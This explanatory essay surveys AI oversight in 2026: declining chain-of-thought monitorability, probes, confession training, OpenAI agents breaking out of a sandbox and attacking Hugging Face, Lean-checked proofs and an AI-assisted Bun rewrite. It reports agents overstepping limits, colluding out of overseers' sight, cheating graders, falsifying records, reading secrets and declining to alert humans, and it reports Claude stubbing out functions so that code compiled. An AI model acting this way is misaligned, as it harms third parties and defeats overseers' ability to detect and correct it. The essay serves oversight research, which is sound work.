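Six months later, GPT-6 Astra did much worse on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Its controllability score was 60.9%, up from Sol's 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast.

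Controllability matters mainly if a model has a reason to mislead its overseers, and OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could escape detection comes largely from tests in which it was told to try. Functional loss of control can happen without such a reason, so the more relevant tests are those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that measure monitorability without any instruction to evade, and AISI's tests of how much a model can do without writing anything down.

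凤凰网 reports that, in AISI's tests, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The hardest problems that previously tested models could solve without written working would take such a student about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took. Overseers can therefore no longer assume that a problem this hard forces the model to show its work, though the result does not mean that Astra usually leaves its reasoning out.

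Forkast links the change to a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Factors other than architecture also contribute. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Pachocki and colleagues (November 2026), examined several stages of building a model and found that some architectural changes improved reasoning without written text, as did lower perplexity after the first stage of training.

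Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training, so developers can make written reasoning less necessary just by improving the model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that lower perplexity goes with less need for written reasoning.

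Pachocki and colleagues also found that controllability can rise when developers reward a model for successful results or train it on text that other models wrote, although in March further training after the first stage had appeared to lower it. They describe both unwritten reasoning and controllability as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 position paper. Pachocki has also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

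AISI's latest measurements are consistent with OpenAI's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties AISI tracks before models' release are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline in Gemini 4 Argon, so the problem affects more than one company. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for harmful behaviour that requires long reasoning.

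A complete move from written to internal reasoning is still a prediction, and the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether it will happen. Redwood Research (2026), a non-profit AI safety organisation, wants companies to report regularly on how far their architectures allow this move, and outsiders to verify the reports.

### A better-aligned model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

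Fewer flags can mean that a model causes fewer problems, or that the monitor catches a smaller share of them and the record is less informative. Suppose the older model causes 100 problems and a monitor catches 80% of them, giving 80 flags. The newer model would get 40 flags if it caused 50 problems and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it caused 100 problems and the monitor caught only 40%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra causes fewer problems, because it also did better in tests of respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks.

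If OpenAI is right about Astra's alignment and monitorability, the model shows that alignment can improve while monitorability gets worse. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI plays down how much monitorability it has lost. It quotes the company's view that a model's underlying alignment is the main protection against harm from misalignment and has no substitute. That may well be true of harm from misalignment, but alignment does not help staff find out that an aligned agent is working from an old list.

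### Memories that people can read

Current AI systems generally store their memories as text and exchange text messages with other systems, so investigators can look up what an agent was relying on when it made a mistake.

Text saved in an agent's memory can already cause trouble. Suppose a clerk tells an agent to skip a second check on payments during a computer outage. The agent saves this as a general rule and skips the check for months. A test that started with an empty memory would have missed this problem because the rule did not yet exist. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* mainly covers attackers who plant such entries, but its remedies also apply to honest misunderstandings. They include expiry dates, limits on what an agent may save, and a review before anything becomes permanent.

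Those remedies are easiest to apply when people can read the entries. Engineers may come to prefer memories stored as long lists of numbers, which a model can search and use directly. Staff who opened the clerk's rule in that form could not recognise it as an instruction. Agents might also exchange such numbers instead of written messages, which Redwood Research warns could quickly make their communication much harder to monitor.

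Developers might also let a model keep learning between sessions by changing the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model in use in June would then differ from the one testers approved in January, and two customers might have different models under the same name. Taylor presents these changes to memory and learning as future possibilities.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an input. Activations exist whether or not the model writes anything, so they could replace some of the evidence that written reasoning now provides.

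The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as records marked outdated or current, and find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Suppose a model has only three activations. An outdated record produces (5, 2, 0) and a current one produces (0, 2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 5 and 0, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the two records.

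Further training can make the probe useless without removing the information about whether a record is outdated. If the updated model produces (0, 2, 5) for an outdated record and (0, 2, 0) for a current one, the probe scores both as zero. Researchers could fit a new probe with weights (0, 0, 1), but only if they realised the old one had stopped working. Taylor calls such changes representational drift and wants researchers to measure how much drift training causes.

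A harder problem would arise if models came to rely on concepts that people have no name for, because researchers could not label examples of them. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how much this will happen and how much it would matter.

Interpretability already has some practical successes, and developers have begun to use linear probes in some products. According to Taylor, when researchers deliberately build a model with a hidden goal that the model is aware of, they can usually find the goal by examining the model's internals or by other methods. Faults that the model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. This matters for functional loss of control because an agent with an outdated list may have no internal sign that anything is wrong. More advanced interpretability methods remain experimental, and AISI does not consider them mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

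### Training models to report on their work

Developers can also train a model to report honestly on what it has done. After a task, for example, a model might write a "confession" saying that it skipped a test or guessed a missing figure. If the model is reliable, this saves overseers from searching a long record for the same information.

Training a model to report honestly helps oversight only if the honesty carries over to real use. Trainers can reward an honest report only when they know what happened, which is easiest on short tasks with clear answers. As people give models longer and less familiar work, training covers a smaller share of what the models do. Experts disagreed about whether the honesty would carry over, though many thought that with enough effort the method could become a central part of oversight.

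An honest model also can't report what it doesn't know. The bank's agent could have truthfully reported closing 24,000 accounts marked as dormant and still misled the staff.

A related approach aims to make written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the text reduces an observer's uncertainty:

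*information gained = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading.*

Suppose a model approves half of all loan applications. Before reading its reasoning, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about each decision, as with a coin toss. If the reasoning lets the observer predict both approvals and refusals correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits. At 60% accuracy, it supplies only about 0.03 bits.

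Bakker, Anwar and two co-authors tried this on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less monitorable, including one that had learned to write shorter reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. The extra training also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses in models whose reasoning they had not degraded.

These are the most direct results so far supporting the view that developers can recover lost evidence, but they have limits. The measure does not guarantee a useful explanation, because a chain of thought that contained only the decision, with no reasons, would still carry a full bit of information. None of the three damaged models had lost monitorability because of a new architecture, and that kind of loss may be harder to offset.

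### Whether new evidence can outpace the losses

The optimistic case rests on several arguments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems leave logs, chains of thought and activations, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. Companies can also monitor an AI agent continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. AI can speed up the development of oversight tools, and more capable systems may need less oversight because they make fewer mistakes.

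All of this could be true even as each part of the record becomes less informative. More logs do not help if they omit the reason for an action, and a drop in mistakes is hard to confirm when the evidence used to count them has weakened. The losses are also better documented than the gains so far. AISI and OpenAI have measured declines in leading models, while the clearest evidence of recovery comes from test models that researchers had deliberately degraded. That may change quickly, because research on replacements is young and developers now have a strong reason to fund it.

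A more capable model may recognise more tests and need less written reasoning, so a company that relies on tests and on reading the model's reasoning could lose much of its evidence with one upgrade. Taylor therefore recommends using varied methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. Developers should also keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that these remain an independent check. That second recommendation conflicts somewhat with Bakker and Anwar's method, which trains the chain of thought directly, though without using a monitor's verdicts.

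Developers often do not track the properties their oversight depends on, and AISI warns that some losses could therefore go unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies publish standard monitorability tests for their models, and Meta's 2026 framework sets a threshold for losing the ability to evaluate models. Taylor wants risk assessments to forecast whether key properties will last, so that a safety argument does not stop holding without anyone noticing. Taylor also recommends keeping logs complete enough to reproduce worrying behaviour, so that investigators can later re-examine an incident with better methods.

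## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, 2026: rogue agents or failed safeguards

Detailed logs are little help during an incident if nobody is reading them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents that should have been isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test.

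Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. On their evidence, the agents pursued aims OpenAI did not share and worked around its restrictions, so this was goal-directed rogue behaviour. But OpenAI also missed several chances to find out what was happening, for reasons that had little to do with the agents' aims.

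### What OpenAI saw, and when

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a timeline of the incident.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access. | The warning did not lead to an effective response. |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in a cybersecurity test, and to the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
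| 5 July | An internal service had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. | They took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
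| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual account activity. | Responders investigated and began stopping the tests. |

Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage did not know about it. They were probably working from a process model of a software service with a security hole, and the repair fitted that model. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet by another route.

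OpenAI's two publications of that day differ slightly on how much this matters. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

The best evidence was in the agents' chains of thought. One agent called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to take part. Another noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike the weakening evidence that AISI describes, these chains of thought were still highly informative. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it did not do so in these tests.

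The agents did not raise the alarm either. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six in which an agent considered telling a human, but none of those agents did.

### How long it took to stop the agents

The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Almost all of the delay was in detection, and stopping everything the moment the alert arrived would have saved less than 3% of the total time.

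The agents still did damage in those five and a half hours. They were already inside OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring tool.

The attack on Hugging Face had already died down without OpenAI's overseers stopping it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

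OpenAI took longer to switch off the models than to stop the tests. It had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July they shut down another version they had since discovered. The last known shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned the models and the computers they ran on.

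OpenAI has since changed its monitoring and its rules for responding to alerts. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a given kind at once. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

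According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Even allowing an hour for the new procedure, the team would have had most of a day to spare. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI made it after studying this incident and, with hindsight, improved the monitors it used in the investigation. It also covers only detection, not whether staff would have acted on the alert. On 27 June they received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test run.

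### Gaps in the public record

OpenAI's account of the incident is 37 pages long and the independent investigation's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent account covers the agents but not their overseers. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own response. Everything known about who saw what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI.

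OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue in June, or how widely the team that noticed the problem in May shared its warning. It says it is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response. The investigation covers events only up to 13 July, so nobody outside the company has published a check on the following week, when the agents moved into OpenAI's systems.

The evidence about the agents has limits too. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how the main research model was trained and used.

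The two accounts of the agents' attempts to falsify records of their actions are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says the attempts did not affect the logs its monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had succeeded in falsifying part of the record. These falsifications were small tests, apparently aimed at fooling the automatic grader and not people. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received, but neither account makes clear whether they did.

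More activity came to light in September, including an attack by OpenAI agents on a public software repository.

### Misaligned models or weak security

Many AI safety researchers treat the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, and the transcripts support this view. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in, though many had noted that the attack was out of bounds. OpenAI also calls the behaviour misaligned and traces it partly to training that had rewarded cheating. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

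The test itself made matters worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of them may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way around it.

Security specialists can argue that OpenAI had adequate safeguards but left them off. When the company repeated the test under the conditions its customers get, with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI already offered to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

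That is a strong argument against blaming the models alone, but a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 agents, and a single agent started the message board. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with the security specialists that this was primarily a security failure and that known methods would have prevented it. They also agree with the safety researchers that the problem is urgent, because controlling more capable agents will take more than thirty-year-old security practice. They would direct additional funding to control instead of alignment: research on new methods, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes in how companies are run so that staff use those tools. They also want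 companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They remain cautiously optimistic, partly because the agents were bad at covering their tracks and the behaviour became public before it caused serious harm. But OpenAI took eight days to notice agents that made almost no effort to hide from people, and later models may leave fewer traces. Alignment also reduces the demands on every other safeguard, since a barrier that can withstand a few stray attempts may not withstand hundreds of agents pooling what they learn.

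Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, reject the idea of rogue AI altogether. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the idea is contradictory because it requires a system to have general intelligence yet be unable to see when carrying out a command has become absurd. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it makes sense. They argue that language models only extend a story already under way, so the incident shows a limit of the models' intelligence.

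Archer and Suhendra's view fits the fact that the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but spent days trying to get past a check on their methods that OpenAI's grader did not perform. It is harder to square with the objections some agents raised. Some questioned the plan, a few refused to join, and when one asked the others for permission to email a stranger, another vetoed the idea as unethical. Archer and Suhendra could answer that writing down an objection is different from taking responsibility for a plan, but then it is hard to say what behaviour would count against their view. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials whether or not the agents understood what they were doing, so rogue behaviour in the sense relevant to control doesn't require that kind of reflection.

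After the summer, AI companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments. In the most recent contribution, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. OpenAI's repair of 5 July supports her argument. The company strengthened the barrier, but agents got past it within three days and nobody noticed for another eleven days.

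Containment can sometimes work before anyone understands the problem, as when automatic trading limits stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order. But it requires knowing which routes to block, and here the agents found new ones. The events of June also add to Verma's argument by suggesting that detection is not control either if the people who receive the warning decide to carry on.

### One event, two failures

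A definition that ignores motives makes the dispute easier to sort out. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, count an event as loss of control if it meets three conditions:

*the agent takes an action its operator has not authorised + the action has an observable effect outside the agent + no safeguard interrupts that effect.*

Thinking about a forbidden action does not count, and neither does an attempt that a safeguard blocks. The break-in at Hugging Face qualifies, but one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July would not qualify on its own, because OpenAI's network controls stopped it.

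Misalignment explains why the agents took unauthorised actions, while weak safeguards explain why nothing interrupted them. The incident required both, so proponents of either explanation can truthfully say that fixing the problem they identify would have prevented it. They still disagree about which problem companies can fix more reliably, and at what cost.

Ying and colleagues also show that an agent can meet all three conditions with no improper aim. They ran five models through 1,800 simulated office and technical jobs. In some runs, the software shortened the agent's record of its work, as often happens on long jobs, and left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. An agent preparing a software release might then publish it after someone had ordered a stop. When the limits were missing and a forbidden action was possible, agents met all three conditions in 55% of runs in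 the main experiment and 62% in ten further kinds of work. Restoring the limits reduced the rate in those ten kinds of work to zero.

That was zero in 250 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 240 agents in 20,000, and OpenAI had started tens of thousands. The remedy also only partly fits the July incident. Those agents had instructions to use one particular method, and many wrote that they were breaking the rules as they did so. Most of them had not forgotten the rules, though a reminder might still have helped, as the customer instructions did.

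The definition leaves out cases that matter for functional loss of control. The bank's agent had authority to close every account on its list, so none of its actions would meet the definition. But a small unauthorised change would meet it even if a supervisor noticed and reversed the change a minute later, having never lost the ability to correct it. The definition covers what an agent did but not whether people could see it and respond in time, which OpenAI could not do for most of July.

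### Remedies that do not depend on the cause

Some remedies address only one of the two explanations. Better alignment training would not have told OpenAI's leaders about the message board, and patching the flaws the agents used would not make them less likely to look for others. Measures that limit what agents can do, or help people notice problems sooner, are more dependable because they work whatever the agents' aims.

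Monitoring every test is the most obvious of these. It should cover actions as well as written reasoning, because the reasoning may become less informative. It should also avoid producing more alarms than staff can respond to. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent got into the habit of approving requests, and people who receive too many alarms at night could develop the same habit.

OpenAI's new pause rule addresses the weakness exposed on 27 June. Under the rule, the staff on call that day would have had to show that the alarm was false, but the alarm was real. The rule will sometimes stop harmless and expensive work, which is a reason to make restarting easy and to record who approved it. OpenAI says it will specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents leave these powers vague.

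Companies also need to keep a current list of every running copy of a model and practice shutting them all down. The version that OpenAI found on 29 July would have been a problem even if the models had been perfectly aligned but faulty.

Giving agents an acceptable way to fail would reduce the pressure to cheat. OpenAI is training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and test designers can remove tasks that have no solution. Adding a way for agents to contact a person would take little effort. One agent recognised a serious breach at Hugging Face and considered notifying someone, but concluded that there was no user to tell. Some agents would have continued even with a reporting channel, but one report on 10 July could have been enough for people to intervene.

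Finally, companies could connect the warnings they already receive. OpenAI staff noticed parts of the same problem in May, June and early July, but decision-makers did not put them together. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's proposal focuses on why the agents acted as they did, but investigators would also need to see the alerts, speak to the staff who received them and learn why the company let a test continue.

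## Machine-checked proofs and rewritten programs: control with little understanding

Staff at Knight Capital and OpenAI lost control partly because they misunderstood what their systems were doing. But people can sometimes keep control of work they do not fully understand by checking the result, which can be far easier than following how an AI system produced it. In 2026, mathematicians relied on such checks to accept AI-written proofs they had not read, and an engineer relied on them to replace half a million lines of a widely used program with AI-written code that he could not have read in full.

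Some results take only a short calculation to check. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial formula that moves points around in space never sends two points to the same place if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes a counterexample, found with AI, that fits into one social media post. A mathematician can check it without knowing how the AI found it, by working out the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and then confirming that the formula sends different points to the same place.

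### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Most proofs are much longer. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners furthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides, three dimensions and a diameter of three, so it exactly meets this limit.

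Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's proposal in 2010 with a polytope whose diameter was 5% over the limit. A larger polynomial limit, such as the square of the number of sides times the number of dimensions, could still have held. The question matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems by moving from corner to corner of a polytope. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration in 2010 that did not settle the question. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial limit works.

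*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing time the model used or how far researchers steered it. Specialists believed the result anyway. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote, "I have not looked at the proof", but accepted the result because it came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean.

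*A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (Allamigeon, Canu and Strub, 2023) had already used a proof checker, Coq, on the original conjecture. Coq explicitly computed the corners, edges and diameter of a counterexample. According to an AI system that Huiberts used, the smallest polytope in the new proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten quintillion digits. No computer could list that polytope's corners, so Lean has to check the argument instead.

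### What Lean checks and what people must read

An author, human or AI, first states the theorem in Lean's formal language and adds any necessary definitions missing from Lean's library. The author then writes the proof, often using commands that fill in routine steps. Lean expands this into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, earlier theorems or axioms. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

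An example is the theorem that every multiple of four is even. A number is a multiple of four if it equals 4*k* for some whole number *k*, and even if it equals 2*m* for some whole number *m*. The proof chooses *m* = 2*k*, and the kernel confirms that 4*k* = 2 × 2*k*. If an author chose *m* = 3*k*, the kernel would reject the proof because 4*k* does not equal 2 × 3*k* for every *k*.

The check is the same whether the proof came from a careful mathematician, a model that guessed, or a model trying to deceive. A dishonest author might try to tamper with the checking software, and Lean's *Comparator* is meant to give a trustworthy verdict even then. It runs the submitted code in a restricted environment, compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, and can have a second, independently written kernel repeat the check.

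People still have to read three things, starting with the statement. It should say that for every polynomial there is a polytope whose diameter exceeds it. If the author accidentally reversed the order, it would say that for every polytope there is a polynomial that its diameter exceeds. This is trivially true, because zero counts as a polynomial and any polytope with at least two corners has a diameter above zero. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and the conjecture would remain open.

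The definitions can also give a formula that looks right on paper a different meaning in Lean. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the author has declared the numbers to be natural numbers, which cannot be negative.

The last thing to read is the list of assumptions. An author can add an axiom to Lean, even one that asserts the theorem itself, or leave a gap that Lean marks as unproved. Lean can print every assumption a theorem depends on, so a reader can spot either problem quickly.

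Checking the formal statements is much less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, for ten earlier OpenAI results, a reader could check twelve formal statements and their axioms instead of 249 pages, though each statement also depends on definitions. At that time, the release listed the review status as "agent-reviewed". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says staff helped translate the proofs into Lean and take responsibility for their correctness.

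A certificate covers only the theorem that Lean has accepted. In October OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof in its public collection "could have issues", as Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection*. On 4 December it added six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. Nobody had run the formal proof by then, according to *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Lean has since accepted the central theorem, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports. That theorem gives one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which needs a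 separate check.

Mathematicians can therefore keep false theorems out of their field without understanding the proofs, but using a theorem correctly still requires understanding. Huiberts explains that the Hirsch result does not imply that the simplex method is slow in practice, because real software does not move strictly from corner to corner, and small changes to a problem's limits provably make the method fast. No certificate contains that information. According to Kalai, specialists are planning an online seminar to study the new results.

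### The Bun rewrite

Most software has no formal statement to prove, so programmers usually rely on tests. Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript software, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors Bun kept having. Sumner describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026).

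The old version had about 535,000 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and added just over a million lines in 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them. Sumner read "a lot" of the code next to the original, but spent much of his time supervising the process. For each piece of code, two other copies of Claude were shown only the change and told to find faults. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and when Claude repeated a mistake, he changed its instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

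One early mistake showed why the choice of check matters. Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, meaning that the computer could translate it into a runnable program. Claude did so partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, which left code that compiled but could not have done Bun's job.

Bun's tests were a much better check. They run JavaScript and compare the results with the expected ones, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner waited until the new version passed every test on all six platforms, confirmed that the tests were really running, and tried some commands himself. He merged the new code into the main codebase on 14 May, but was not yet confident enough to release it.

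The tests missed at least 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Some web pages stopped updating properly during development. | Rust removes certain debugging checks from release builds. One of them contained a step the program needed. |
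| Some large projects crashed. | Claude had left in a temporary value that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. |
| Some text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program. | The old code ignored the leftover byte, and the new code did not. |

Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. A hundred tests with small projects are little evidence that a program can handle a project with 300,000 file names, whereas a proof about all polytopes covers every one. Code can also pass its tests on one computer and fail on another if it uses operations whose effect Rust does not define. According to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, someone reported the day after the merge that Bun's Rust code failed a check by Miri, a tool that looks for such operations. Sumner's team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code and constantly feeds Bun machine-generated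 input to find crashes.

Anthropic began using the new version in its coding agent, Claude Code, on 17 June. Sumner says barely anyone noticed, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. The hosting company Prisma reported that the rewrite handled failures it had suffered with the old version. These reports are encouraging, but users could not have found faults in features they never used.

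Sumner had announced the public release for 7 July, but it came on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), released in September, fixed 202 issues, but its release notes do not attribute them to the rewrite. In November a Japanese developer described four things that broke after upgrading, in エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026). Changes such as stricter rules for settings files look at least partly deliberate.

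Nothing in this history suggests that Sumner's team lost control of Bun. The old version remained available, and the team could find and fix the faults people reported. But the team also had some understanding of the new code. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and the rewrite kept the old code's structure, so people who knew the old code could find their way around the new code. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests among the conditions for repeating the project.

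The old program also showed what the new one should do. New features have no such reference, and Claude has since proposed many of them, along with many other changes. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later counted more than 5,000 open proposals of all kinds. Unmerged proposals do no harm, but the team now faces the same review pressure as other companies that use coding agents.

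### The good regulator theorem

Mathematicians can control which proofs they accept without knowing how the AI works. This is hard to reconcile with a common reading of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, that a controller must contain a model of what it controls.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower. A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest good regulators always give the same response to the same state.

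Suppose one of the best regulators sometimes gives response A to a certain state and sometimes response B. If A and B led to different outcomes, always giving whichever response led to the more common outcome would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator would not have been among the best. If they led to the same outcome, dropping one of them would make the regulator simpler.

A table with one response for each state can therefore describe the simplest regulator. For a thermostat, the table might list "heat on" for freezing, "heat on" for cool, and "heat off" for warm. In the theorem, "being a model" means only having such a table. The regulator need not contain a description of the room or predict anything.

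Critics have pointed out that this requires very little. If one response is best in every state, the table has the same entry throughout, and a regulator that ignores the system completely counts as a model of it. A regulator can also be "good" in this sense but useless, such as one that always keeps a room at 5 degrees. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's actual state, which Knight's staff had great difficulty finding out.

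The AI researcher John Wentworth, who criticised the theorem along similar lines in 2021, proved a version closer to the popular reading. In it, a regulator has to record what it observes before it learns which of many possible goals it must meet. If the goals are varied enough, the regulator has to record all the information its observations contain about the system.

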